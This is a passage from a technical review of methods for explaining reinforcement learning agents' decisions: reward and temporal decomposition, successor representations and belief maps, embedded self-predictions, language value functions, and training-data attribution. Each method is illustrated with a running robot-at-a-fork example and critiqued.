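The second experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. The agent, Jade, had to collect materials and build tools in a certain order to reach a diamond worth 50 points. Other achievements earned between −1 and 1. Of the fifteen predictors, ten covered desirable achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and four covered undesirable ones, such as making a sword or killing a zombie. The last tracked health, which could produce both rewards and penalties.

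To test faithfulness, Alabdulkarim and colleagues added the values of the positive predictors, including health, in each state and subtracted those of the negative ones. They compared the result with the agent's own value estimate over nine runs from different starting points. The average error was 3.13 per cent, ranging from 2.45 to 3.82, and the two plotted lines almost coincide. The paper takes this as evidence that the policies learned by the predictors closely match the agent's.

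Most of that match probably follows from arithmetic. In Crafter, both the agent and the predictors used PPO with a discount factor of 0.95. Each predictor learned from the agent's own rollouts and trained its own critic. A critic trained this way estimates the discounted reward that the agent will collect from one source under its current policy, with no maximum over actions. Writing this as V_c(s) for each source, with penalties as positive numbers, gives:

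V(s) = Σ V_c(s) over positive sources and health − Σ V_c(s) over negative sources

As in reward decomposition, the parts add up for any policy, as long as they all refer to the same policy. Even if an agent pressed buttons at random, the outputs of perfectly trained critics would add up exactly to its value. The 3.13 per cent error therefore measures how accurately the networks learned their values and whether the fifteen sources cover all of the reward. It is a useful check on training, but a low error does not show that the predictors explain why Jade prefers one action to another.

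The comparison of actions in the same experiment supports this. Although the values were nearly equal, the combined predictors picked Jade's action only 73.35 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on the influences scored 60.71 per cent over all 11 actions and 69.61 per cent over the four movements. Alabdulkarim and colleagues compare these results with 9 per cent for random guessing, but always guessing Jade's most common action would be a stronger baseline.

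The Crafter predictors are closer to reward decomposition than the published equation suggests, and they would avoid the error at the fork. Critics trained on the robot's own rollouts would give the stairs an influence of zero along the whole long route, and 1.8 and 2 in the two cells of the short route. But the trained robot no longer enters those two cells, and PPO discards old experience, so the estimates there could become inaccurate. All nine test runs followed Jade's own choices, and the error could be much larger along the alternative trajectories that every explanation also needs.

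### Choosing which influence to mention

The diamond's reward is so large that, with a discount factor of 0.95, a diamond 77 steps away contributes about as much as an immediate reward of 1. Local explanations based on raw influences would therefore mention the diamond for almost every decision near it. Alabdulkarim and colleagues standardise the influences to correct for these differences in reward. On a graph, each achievement's influence then rises until Jade completes it and drops immediately afterwards, which shows the order of the subgoals. But a high standardised influence means that a source matters more than usual at that moment, and a different source may contribute most to the agent's value.

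The health influence is harder to interpret. Its predictor keeps the sign of the reward, because splitting the signal into gains and losses would have required changing the environment's reward. A state where Jade is about to lose health therefore has a low health influence, and standardising the values preserves their order. Since the system searches for the highest influences, health should appear in the formula mainly when Jade is about to recover. The example explanation nevertheless describes Jade as "fearing for its health" in the dense forest. Separate predictors for injury and recovery would remove the ambiguity.

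### Predicting Jade's behaviour

The journal version also includes a study of the Crafter explanations with 96 participants. To stop people from relying on their knowledge of Minecraft, the researchers changed the pictures so that trees looked like rocks and zombies like ducks. Participants predicted one of Jade's choices, saw an explanation or only the correct answer, and then answered a question about a later decision.

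Accuracy rose from 40.6 to 71.9 per cent in the group given influence explanations, stayed at 28.1 per cent in the group shown Jade's value for each option, and fell from 37.5 to 34.4 per cent in the group given no explanation. This time the statistics are sound, as the reported χ² of 13.327 is well above the 5.991 required for significance with two degrees of freedom. The influence group also made smaller errors when ranking the factors behind each of Jade's options in the first scenario.

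These results show that people understood the explanations, but they are weaker evidence that the explanations were true. Alabdulkarim and colleagues state that the correct answers in the prediction task "relate to the influence with the highest value", so the predictors helped determine which answers counted as correct. The ranking task asked about the same influences that participants had just seen listed. If a predictor had been wrong about Jade's reasons, participants who believed the explanation could still have scored well.

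Some participants wanted information that the predictors could not provide, such as the rules of the game or Jade's overall goal. One person answered every question correctly but still could not understand Jade's motives. Another wrote that the descriptions "explain what Jade is doing, but not necessarily why".

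## Recording expected states, events and times of reward

Influence predictors and reward decomposition both identify the source of a reward, but neither records which states the agent expects to pass through or when it expects the reward. Other methods record these by changing what the agent adds up. A Q-value is a discounted total of rewards, and almost the same update can total anything else that happens at each step, such as visits to a particular cell.

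### The successor representation

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it, and showed that an agent can learn this description with the same machinery that it uses to learn values. The result is the successor representation. In the form that *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) gives, it counts the agent's arrivals in state *x* after it leaves state *s*:

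M(s, x) = expected value of [ 1(s₁ = x) + γ 1(s₂ = x) + γ² 1(s₃ = x) + … ]

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the next states, and 1(s₁ = x) is 1 if s₁ is *x* and 0 otherwise. A later arrival counts for less, just as a later reward does. If we fix the robot's first action at the fork, as a Q-value does, the discounted arrivals are:

| Place | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Two cells of the short route | 1, 0.9 | 0, 0 |
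| Five cells of the long route | 0 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 |
| Goal | 0.648 | 0.590 |
| Stairs | 0.162 | 0 |

On the short route, the robot reaches the goal on its third step in four runs out of five, so the entry for the goal is 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648. Multiplying each entry by the reward for arriving there and adding the results recovers the Q-values, which are 0.648 × 10 − 0.162 × 10 = 4.86 for the short route and 0.590 × 10 = 5.90 for the long one.

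Because the table separates the robot's movements from its rewards, anyone can combine it with different rewards. Suppose the robot now loses 2 points whenever it enters the third cell of the long route. The long route's value drops by 0.81 × 2 to 4.28, so the short route is now better. Reward decomposition could not have predicted this, because that cell earned nothing in training and so had no component.

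The table describes only one policy, however. If the new rewards made the robot turn back somewhere, the old counts would no longer apply.

### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' argument that nobody can recover an agent's intended outcomes from its Q-values led them to record those outcomes during training. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate from psychology that about 70 per cent of everyday explanations refer to intentions. Their belief map, H, is a form of successor representation that changes in step with the Q-values. After each transition, the algorithm makes two updates:

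Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a⁺) − Q(s, a) ]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a) ]

As in reward decomposition, a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. H(s, a) is a map with one entry for every state and action, and 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. *SR-Reward* (2025) gives the same recursion for a successor representation over states and actions. Yau and colleagues add the link to the Q-values by using the same transition, learning rate and next action for both. The agent never uses H, so it learns exactly as it would without H.

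The method assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The last step of the short route breaks this assumption because it can earn either 10 or −10. We can restore the assumption by giving the goal and the stairs their own entries and counting arrivals there. For the last step, the true entries are 0.8 for the goal and 0.2 for the stairs. With α = 0.1, a fall changes them to 0.72 and 0.28. The step's estimated value is then 0.72 × 10 − 0.28 × 10 = 4.4, the same as in ordinary Q-learning.

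Yau and colleagues prove that this agreement holds after every update. If R holds the reward for each entry, their consistency theorem states that

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a) × R

where the sum runs over all the entries in the map. The proof is by induction. Assume that the equation holds for every state and action before an update. Multiplying the new map by the rewards then gives

(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a⁺) ]

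which is exactly the new Q-value. The equation therefore still holds afterwards. It holds at the start of training if all the entries in both tables are zero.

If the tables start from other values, there is a gap between Q and the value that the map implies. Subtracting one update from the other shows that the gap follows an update of its own:

gap(s, a) ← (1 − α) gap(s, a) + αγ gap(s′, a⁺)

The gap therefore shrinks in states where the agent keeps learning but remains in states it rarely visits. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks because they start from random weights. Adjusting those weights for one transition also changes the outputs for other states, which breaks the induction step. Yau and colleagues train a second network for H alongside the deep Q-network and rely on both converging.

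A belief map can be consistent with the Q-values and still be wrong. Yau and colleagues checked their programs by multiplying the learned maps by the rewards and comparing the results with the Q-values. At the fork, this check would miss any error in the entries for the corridor cells, because those cells earn no reward. In Cartpole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, the standard reward is 1 point per step, so a map with the right total number of visits would pass even if it assigned them to the wrong states. The better reason to trust a tabular belief map is that it is learned from the same transitions as the Q-values, in the same proportions.

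### What the maps showed

In Yau and colleagues' simplified blackjack, the agent can only draw another card or stop, and four extra states record whether it went bust, won, drew or lost. They trained the agent on 500,000 hands and examined its map for drawing a card when it held 10 and the dealer showed 7. The map peaked at 20, because all face cards are worth 10, and had low values for small totals, which fewer sequences of cards pass through. The agent evidently expected to keep drawing until it had a high total.

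The map exaggerated the chance of going bust for the blackjack agent that learned from a small, fixed replay buffer. No single card can take the agent's hand of 7 over 21, so the extra busts must come from later draws. The map counts busts as often as they occurred in the transitions that trained the Q-values, so it can show this exaggeration, which a simulation with real cards could not.

Similarly, if three of the ten short runs in a robot's buffer ended on the stairs, its stairs entry for the last step would settle near 0.3, not the true 0.2. Yau and colleagues present the blackjack result only as coloured plots for one hand, and don't give the buffer size or the probability of a bust. The plots show that beliefs and simulations can differ, but not how often or by how much.

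In Cartpole, the maps and simulations disagreed even for a reasonably stable agent. The simulation always follows the same path from the same starting point, but tiny differences in that point lead to very different paths. Yau and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 162 coarse states, so the agent could not tell nearby starting points apart. Its map spread the expected visits over many states, whereas the simulation showed only one path.

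In Taxi, the map at the start of a trip superimposed several possible routes, as well as the outward and return journeys, because the maps add visits together. As the taxi moved, these narrowed to a single shortest path to the destination. A map of totals does not show the order of the visits or which cells belong to the same route. Subtracting one action's map from another's gives a contrastive explanation. In one state, this showed that the alternative action would leave the taxi stuck. The deep network's maps gave similar but blurrier explanations.

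A contrastive explanation can miss the reason for a choice, just as a simulation with a single forced action can, because the map assumes the agent follows its own policy after the first action. The robot with a stairs penalty of 12 turns back after one step along the short route, so the stairs entry for that step is zero. The entry for continuing from the next cell is 0.18.

The maps are also large. Cartpole, with 162 states and two actions, has 324 Q-values but 104,976 belief-map entries. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits small problems whose states are easy to draw. Towers and colleagues point out that nobody has shown it scales to complex environments.

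### From states to chosen features

A shorter record is possible if the agent predicts a few chosen features of the future instead of every state. Yau and colleagues suggest using concepts that people recognise, so that an explanation could say that a chess move will lead to a pinned knight. The mathematics for this already existed. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for each step as a weighted sum of features:

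r = φ · w

The vector φ describes what happened on the step, and *w* gives the number of points for each feature. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of φ, so

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

If φ has a separate entry for every possible transition, ψ is a successor representation that counts transitions instead of states. With fewer features, ψ is a summary. For the robot, the features might be reaching the goal, falling down the stairs and taking a step. The totals are then (0.648, 0.162, 2.71) for the short route and (0.590, 0, 4.69) for the long one, and the weights are (10, −10, 0).

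Steps have a weight of zero because training didn't penalize them, but an engineer can still use their totals to work out the effect of adding a penalty for electricity use. Each point of penalty per step lowers the short route's value by 2.71 and the long route's by 4.69, so the short route becomes better once the penalty exceeds about 0.53 points per step.

Barreto and colleagues developed successor features to reuse what an agent learns on one task in others, not to explain its decisions. Their agent stores the features for several policies. When the reward changes, it calculates each policy's Q-values with the new reward weights and picks the action with the highest value under any policy. They prove that if the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one.

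More recently, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) applied these predictions to tasks with constraints, and *SR-Reward* derived a reward function from them. The successor measure extends them to continuous spaces by counting expected visits to a region instead of a single state. It could support explanations that include, for example, a robot's expected time within a metre of the stairs.

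### Predictions that the agent must use

A general value function (Sutton et al., 2011) is the expected discounted total of any feature under a given policy. The reward need not be a weighted sum of the features, and the discount factor can differ from the agent's own. However, an agent could learn many such predictions without using any of them to choose actions, and then they might not explain its choices.

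Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, solve this problem by making the agent compute its Q-values from the predictions:

Q(s, a) = C(F(s, a))

F(s, a) is the list of predicted feature totals, and C is a neural network that combines them into one number. The predictions assume that the agent follows its greedy policy, which depends on the predictions. Lin and colleagues call this an embedded self-prediction (ESP) model.

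Lin and colleagues handle the circularity by training the two parts separately. After a transition, the feature network learns to predict the features just observed plus the discounted prediction for the next state, and C learns to predict the usual Q-learning target. Both targets come from older copies of the networks, which stay fixed for a while. Training C doesn't alter the feature network, so the predicted totals can't turn into arbitrary codes that happen to improve the Q-values. They prove that a tabular version learns an optimal policy and predictions as close to the true totals as required, if the features are informative enough and the copies stay fixed for long enough.

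Lin and colleagues explain why the agent prefers one action to another by dividing the difference in Q-values among the features. If C is a weighted sum, each feature contributes its weight times the difference in its predicted total between the two actions. At the fork, the goal contributes −0.58 and the stairs contribute 1.62. Reward decomposition, a special case of this method, gives the same values.

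For other functions they use integrated gradients, which averages the sensitivity of C to each feature along a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen action's. Suppose that C multiplies two features, with predictions of (2, 3) for the chosen action and (1, 1) for the rejected one. Their Q-values are 6 and 1. The average sensitivity is 2 for the first feature and 1.5 for the second. Multiplying these by the differences in the features, 1 and 2, gives contributions of 2 and 3, which add up to the full Q-value difference of 5.

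Lin and colleagues call an explanation "sound" if its contributions add up in this way. More than one way of dividing the total can be sound. Changing the first feature and then the second would give contributions of 1 and 4, while the opposite order would give 3 and 2. The straight line is a reasonable convention, but other paths are also consistent with the agent's Q-values.

The experiments covered Lunar Lander, Cartpole and Tug of War, a strategy game that Lin and colleagues built in StarCraft II. In Tug of War, two players buy buildings that send units along two lanes, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. Over ten training runs per agent, the ESP agents did about as well as ordinary deep Q-networks in Lunar Lander and Cartpole. In Tug of War, an ESP agent with 17 features won nearly every game. A control agent that had the same 17-number bottleneck but wasn't trained to predict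 features consistently failed to learn.

The explanations revealed two faults. When the cart was near the right edge of the track, the Cartpole agent pushed it left, mainly because of the cart's position, which was the right reason. When Lin and colleagues mirrored the state to put the cart near the left edge, the agent still pushed left, but the reason in the explanation was now the pole's angle. This indicated that the agent had not learned to avoid the left edge.

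The other fault explained why the Tug of War agent lost a game. Facing a large attack in the bottom lane, the agent had enough money to defend itself but bought only one building there. It predicted that a better defence would work, but assigned more value to the damage it could later do in the top lane. Lin and colleagues found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training, and suggested training it against more varied opponents.

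The researchers chose and interpreted both cases themselves, and left user studies to future work. They measured the accuracy of the predictions only in states that the trained agent reached. The errors were small there, but could be larger in unfamiliar states, such as the mirrored one, where explanations are most useful for finding faults. The designers must also choose the features, and an explanation can't include anything they leave out.

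### Predicting when rewards will arrive

Temporal reward decomposition divides the future by time step. Towers and colleagues, whose drone example has two routes with different timings, replace each Q-value with N + 1 numbers:

q(s, a) = [ q₁, q₂, …, q_N, q_rest ]

The first N numbers are the expected discounted rewards on each of the next N steps, and the last is the total for all later steps. The agent acts on their sum, which is the Q-value. With N = 3, the robot's vectors at the fork are [0, 0, 4.86, 0] for the short route and [0, 0, 0, 5.90] for the long one.

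The network learns these numbers with a shifted version of the Q-learning target. A reward that is two steps away now will be one step away after the next move, so each number should match the discounted number one place earlier in the next state's vector. If q′ is the vector for the best next action, the target is:

[ r, γq′₁, γq′₂, …, γ(q′_N + q′_rest) ]

The last two predictions merge because a reward N steps away from the next state is N + 1 steps away from the current one. On the long route, for example, the third cell's vector is [0, 0, 8.1, 0]. Shifting it gives [0, 0, 0, 7.29], which is the correct vector for the second cell.

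The training loss compares each number with its own target. Towers and colleagues also tried training the network on the sum alone, as ordinary Q-learning does, and found that it did not learn the right parts. They don't prove that this must fail, but it is to be expected, because a loss on the sum doesn't favor the correct vector over others with the same sum. For the short route, [4.86, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 4.86, 0] both sum to 4.86.

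Long tasks would need a long vector, so the method can also group *w* steps into each number. A network can cover 30 steps with 30 numbers, or with six numbers that each cover five steps. Grouping loses detail within each group. With groups of three, the first number for the short route would be 4.86, which does not show whether the reward comes on the first step or the third.

### Adding the record to finished agents

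Towers and colleagues used publicly available deep Q-networks that already played Atari games, each as a "teacher" for a new network with the longer output. The new network first learned from the teacher's replay buffer for a million steps, then played the game itself for four million. An extra loss term, weighted according to how the two agents' scores compared, encouraged the new network to choose the same actions as the teacher. Each run took about seven hours on one graphics processor.

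The retrained agents scored slightly higher than their teachers:

| Game | Teacher | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores come from one training run per game with N = 25, so the gains may be due to chance. Across three runs per setting, neither the length of the vector nor the size of the groups significantly reduced performance. Training was about 10 per cent slower.

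Engineers can therefore obtain this kind of explanation even if nobody planned for it when training the original agent. But the explanation describes the new agent, which has learned from four million further steps and may act differently from its teacher. Keeping the original policy fixed and training only a new predictor would avoid that problem. Successor representations would also allow this, since they are defined for any fixed policy.

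A predictor that learns from fresh experience still can't recover an agent's original mistakes. For the robot that had ten lucky runs, the predictor would learn the true one-in-five risk of falling, not the zero risk that the robot's Q-values imply. A simulator would show the same one-in-five risk.

### Three kinds of explanation from reward times

The simplest explanation is a graph of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps. In one Space Invaders scene, the graph showed a reward every eight or nine steps, which matches how often the agent can shoot an alien. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the rewards were about 15 steps apart.

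Towers and colleagues also interpret the height of each peak as the agent's confidence. Training limited the rewards in these games to 0 or 1, so an expected reward of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of a reward on that step. The first two peaks in Space Invaders were sharp, while the fourth was spread over about ten steps. This could mean the agent is unsure when or whether the reward will come. Interpreting height as confidence also fails when rewards can be negative. The robot's expected reward on the third step of the short route is 6 before discounting, which is not a probability.

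A second kind of explanation combines the predictions with saliency maps. Towers and colleagues made the maps with GradCAM, a common method. An ordinary Q-value allows only one map per action, but these predictions allow one for each future step. In Breakout, the prediction for the next step depended mainly on the ball, while the prediction for 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks.

The third kind compares two actions. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers subtracted the predictions for doing nothing from those for firing. The difference had a positive spike, then a negative one, and then stayed near zero. Waiting would therefore only delay the reward, presumably because the agent would fire a moment later. The two Q-values would have shown a small preference for firing, but not that the choice affected only when the reward came.

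All of these are illustrations, and Towers and colleagues expect them to be useful for debugging but don't show that they are. The predictions also don't identify the source of a reward, so they propose combining the predictions with reward decomposition to show when each source is likely to produce reward.

### Values written in words

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, replace the number with a language value function, a text in which a language model evaluates a state or action and gives reasons. For the robot's short route, the text might be "The goal is three steps away, but one run in five ends on the stairs." An earlier 2024 paper with the same title introduced such functions as a model of how people judge a course of action.

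The method keeps the structure of the Bellman equation but replaces its arithmetic with instructions to a language model:

V(s) ≈ G₁( G₂(d₁, V(s′₁)), G₂(d₂, V(s′₂)), … )

Each *d* describes in words a short sequence of moves from the current state, and V(s′) is the existing evaluation of the state that sequence leads to. G₂ merges the two texts instead of adding the reward to the discounted future value. G₁ then summarises the results of several sequences instead of averaging them. In a simpler version, the model writes one summary of several complete rollouts.

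A language model can then learn to write similar evaluations by imitating these texts, much as a value network learns from numerical targets. To improve the policy, another model reads the evaluations of the available actions and picks the best action, as instructed, using only those evaluations. The agent then learns to imitate these choices and the reasoning that accompanied them.

Feng and colleagues tested the approach on four tasks. In two mazes, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini received average rewards of about −27 when it chose moves without evaluating them first. The averages rose to −11 and −12 when it first evaluated each move by looking three steps ahead in eight different ways. Written evaluations without lookahead did not reliably help, giving −18 in one maze and −34 in the other.

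A small model trained to evaluate positions in Breakthrough, a board game, on a five-by-five board identified the side with the advantage more than 85 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the best untrained model. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, the full method raised the agent's win rate from about 0.4 to 0.9. The method also learned faster than a conventional reinforcement learning method in FrozenLake, a grid world with holes to avoid.

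These results measure whether the texts lead to good decisions, not whether the reasons they give are true. The Breakthrough evaluations covered threats, the arrangement of pieces and suggested moves, but the test scored only the judgment of which side was ahead, which a model could get right while giving the wrong reasons.

Feng and colleagues' samples contain such errors. They present one text about a maze as an improvement over evaluation without looking ahead, but it places the square (6, 6) one step from the goal in one sentence and two steps away in another. In a second sample, the model was supposed to evaluate moving down but evaluated moving up. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

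Two other problems would remain even if the texts were better written. In the maze experiment, the look-ahead sequences came from random moves, so the texts described what might happen to an agent that moved at random, not what this agent would do. In the version that trains a policy, the finished agent doesn't read the evaluations when it acts, so its behaviour may diverge from them, as the CoinRun agent's behaviour diverged from its value network's estimates.

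The consistency theorem has no equivalent for text, because a paragraph can't be multiplied by a reward map. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the framework relies on analogies and lacks a theoretical foundation. Engineers can still check specific claims, such as that one in five short runs ends on the stairs, by counting the falls in the rollouts that the language model summarised.

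## Tracing a decision back to training experiences

Belief maps and reward predictions describe what an agent expects to happen, but not which experiences led to that expectation. A belief map learned from a skewed replay buffer shows the skew, but not which transitions caused it. Data attribution estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to a model's behaviour. It can only be used if the training data were saved.

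### Leaving one experience out

The most direct way to measure an experience's contribution is to remove it from the log, train the agent again and see what changes. If *f* is any measurable property of the agent, such as a Q-value or the probability of an action, the leave-one-out effect of experience *z* is:

LOO(z) = f(agent trained without z) − f(agent trained on all the data)

Suppose the robot at the fork learns from a fixed log in which it took the last step of the short route 50 times and fell 10 times. The log also covers the long route, and the robot's estimates equal the averages in the log. Removing one outcome of *x* points changes the last cell's value by (6 − *x*)/49. Removing one fall therefore raises the short route's value from 4.86 to 5.12, while removing one arrival lowers it from 4.86 to 4.79.

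The robot takes the long route either way, because both values are below 5.90. Every fall therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero on the robot's choice, even though the falls are the reason for it. Removing any four of them would raise the short route's value to 5.99, and the robot would switch. When several experiences support the same choice, removing one rarely changes a greedy decision.

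Measuring the gap between the two Q-values avoids this problem, since each fall accounts for 0.26 of it. But the effects of single experiences don't add up exactly. The separate effects of the ten falls sum to about 2.6, while removing all ten raises the short route's value by 3.24.

Retraining once per experience also takes far too much compute for a log of a million transitions. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data can differ by more than the effect of removing one transition.

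### Estimating the effect from gradients

TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces retraining with calculus. Most training algorithms adjust a network's weights θ in small steps that reduce a loss ℓ. A step on experience *z* with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(θ, z), where the gradient ∇ℓ lists how sensitive the loss is to each weight. To a first approximation, the same step lowers *f* by η∇f · ∇ℓ. Adding this up over every step that used *z* gives the score:

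TracIn(z) = Σ η ∇f(θ) · ∇ℓ(θ, z)

The dot product multiplies the two sensitivities for each weight and adds the results. It is positive if learning from *z* also lowers *f*, usually the loss on a test example, and close to zero if the two depend on different weights.

This requires a few gradients per experience instead of a whole training run. But it measures what the updates on *z* did at the time, not what the finished agent would have been like without them. Later updates may have undone or enlarged the effect.

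### Removing clusters of trajectories

Attribution is simplest in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. *TREX* (2026), which presents a method for explaining agents with several objectives, argues for working with whole trajectories because an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of experiences, not from independent data points.

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, still retrain agents, but they remove trajectories in groups so that fewer retrainings are needed. A sequence model converts each trajectory into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors. The method then trains one new agent for each cluster, on all the data except that cluster. It attributes a decision to the cluster whose removal most changes the agent's action in that state. If several clusters tie, it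 picks the one whose removal changes the dataset least, according to a vector that summarises all the remaining trajectories.

The last step matters at the fork. Suppose one cluster contains the ten falls and another contains every run along the long route. Removing either one sends the robot down the short route, in the second case because it no longer has any data on the long route. Removing the falls changes the data less, so the method would probably attribute the decision to them.

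The method attributes each decision to a single cluster, which can hide shared causes. If the encoder split the ten falls among four clusters of two or three, removing any one cluster would not stop the robot from taking the long route.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method in a grid world, Seaquest and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, a reproducibility study named after the original, checked four of its claims:

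| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated value of the starting state | partly supported |
| Trajectories in a cluster share a recognisable pattern of behaviour | partly supported |
| Trajectories far from the current state can influence a decision | partly supported |
| People can identify the trajectories behind a decision | not supported |

The original evidence was largely qualitative, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues added a numerical measure for the third claim. They could not support the fourth claim because the original experiment with people was too limited.

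Deshmukh and colleagues report that people in a grid navigation task misidentified the factors behind a decision 30 per cent of the time on average, and overlooked important trajectories. They take this as evidence that people need an attribution method. But if they judged people's answers against the method's own attributions, the disagreement doesn't show whether the people or the method was wrong.

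A whole trajectory is also a coarse unit, because one game of Seaquest can include hunting, dodging and surfacing for air. *Behaviour discovery and attribution for explainable reinforcement learning* (Rishav et al., 2025) divides trajectories into segments that each contain one kind of behaviour, then attributes actions to segments. For the robot, this could separate the fall from the uneventful walk before it.

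### Influential transitions in medical records

For simple enough models, the exact leave-one-out effect of a single transition can be calculated without retraining. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) applies this calculation to off-policy evaluation rather than to tracing decisions. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by one policy to estimate how well a new policy would perform. Hospitals need such estimates because they can't safely try out a new treatment policy on patients.

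Their main estimator works like Q-learning, except that it uses the new policy's next action instead of the best one. It estimates each value as the average over similar transitions in the data. The influence of transition *j* is the change in the policy's estimated value *v* after its removal, as a share of that value:

influence(j) = |v without j − v| / |v|

Removing a transition changes the averages that include it, and those changes spread to every state from which a patient or robot could reach that point. Gottesman and colleagues derived formulas that cover both effects for these averages and for linear models. The same approach works for estimators that reweight whole trajectories.

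For a policy that always takes the short route, the formula gives each fall in the log of 50 attempts an influence of 5.4 per cent and each arrival 1.4 per cent. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the system would show the falls to an expert, who might know that one happened the day a pipe burst. The engineers could then remove that fall and recalculate, or declare the estimate unreliable.

Two rules keep the expert's workload small. If a chain of unusual transitions leads to a high reward, removing any one of them can have the same effect as removing them all, so the expert needs to see only one. If an influential transition leads to a state where the data contain no example of the new policy's next action, the data are insufficient to evaluate the policy, and the system can report this without an expert.

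Gottesman and colleagues applied the method to a cancer simulator and, with practising clinicians, to intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. They report that it identified limitations in the evaluations. The method explains why an estimate is high or low, which is not quite the same as explaining a decision, and the exact formulas don't extend to deep networks. But people can use their own knowledge to answer the question it depends on, which is whether a recorded event is typical.

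### When the agent collects its own data

An agent that learns online, as most PPO agents do, trains on experience that it collects itself. Each experience changes the policy and, through it, the data the agent collects from then on.

An early fall makes the robot less likely to take the short route, so later batches contain fewer falls and fewer arrivals by that route. If we removed this fall and retrained the robot, it would take the short route more often, probably fall a little later, and learn the same lesson. The early fall would then have almost no long-term effect. But if the robot barely explores, an unlucky first fall might stop it from taking a route that it would otherwise have found to be safe, and this one experience would determine the rest of its training.

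Removing a record from a saved log doesn't reproduce either case, because the rest of the log came from policies that had already learned from that record. A true leave-one-out test requires collecting new data after the removal.

### Attribution within one round of PPO

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by considering one round of collection and training at a time. Within a round the batch is fixed, so they can adapt TracIn to measure how each record contributed to that round's updates:

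I(z) = Σ ∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, z)

L is the objective that PPO maximizes, so a positive score means the record pushed *f* up. Each record contains the state, action, reward and the agent's estimates, including the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average.

The target *f* takes one of two forms. The action target, log π(a | s), measures how likely the agent is to take action *a* in state *s*. The return target estimates whether the policy is improving overall. It is the average of log π(a | s) × Â(s, a) over the batch, where Â is the estimated advantage, so it rises when actions with positive advantages become more likely.

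The untrained robot takes each route half the time. Suppose a single weight controls its choice at the fork, and use the advantages worked out earlier for PPO. The scores for the action "take the long route" on the first update are then:

| Record | Advantage | Influence on taking the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Long run | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Short run that reaches the goal | 2.72 | −0.68 |
| Short run that ends on the stairs | −13.48 | 3.37 |

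One fall pushes the robot towards the long route about 26 times as strongly as one successful long run does. Neither the finished policy nor its Q-values contain this information.

### Harmful records

Hu and colleagues found that the records with the most negative influence on the return target had inaccurate advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, some bad moves had large positive advantages and some good moves had negative ones. In MiniGrid, the agent received positive advantages even when it moved away from the goal. For FrozenLake, they also estimated the true advantages by simulating many continuations from each state and action. Many of the most harmful records had advantage estimates with the wrong sign, and the errors were large.

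For example, each of the robot's lucky short runs has an advantage of 2.72, although the short route's true advantage is −0.52, so learning from such a run moves the policy in the wrong direction. Learning from the runs in which the robot falls corrects this.

The return target relies on the same flawed advantages it helps to expose. Hu and colleagues argue that it works because errors in individual records largely cancel out over a batch. At the fork, they can cancel only if the batch contains a fall. If the robot makes ten runs, five of them along the short route, there is about a one in three chance that none of the five ends in a fall on the stairs. The return target would then favour the short route and count the lucky runs as helpful.

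When Hu and colleagues removed the negative records from a single round and trained again from the same starting point, the agent's return consistently improved. They turned this into a training method, iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), which scores and filters the batch in every round. Across six environments, IIF matched standard PPO in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds, while removing records at random made training worse. Discarding every negative record was often worse than discarding only some.

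However, filtering can make the robot's decisions harder to explain. With γ = 0.8, the short route is better on average, so the falls count as harmful and the filter would tend to delete them. The robot would learn the better route faster, but the remaining data would understate the risk of falling.

### How one driving habit formed

Hu and colleagues used the action target to follow one behaviour, slowing down when close behind another vehicle, through training in a driving simulator. For each round, they identified the records that most increased the likelihood of this behaviour, and they found three phases.

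In the first phase, the influential records were those in which the agent slowed down and got a positive advantage, or did something else and got a negative one, almost regardless of the state. In the second phase, they came increasingly from states that resembled the target, in which the agent was also close behind another vehicle. In the third, as training converged, most scores fell close to zero and noise dominated them.

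To measure the change, they connected similar records in a graph and calculated its roughness:

roughness = Σ wᵢⱼ (Iᵢ − Iⱼ)² / Σ wᵢⱼ

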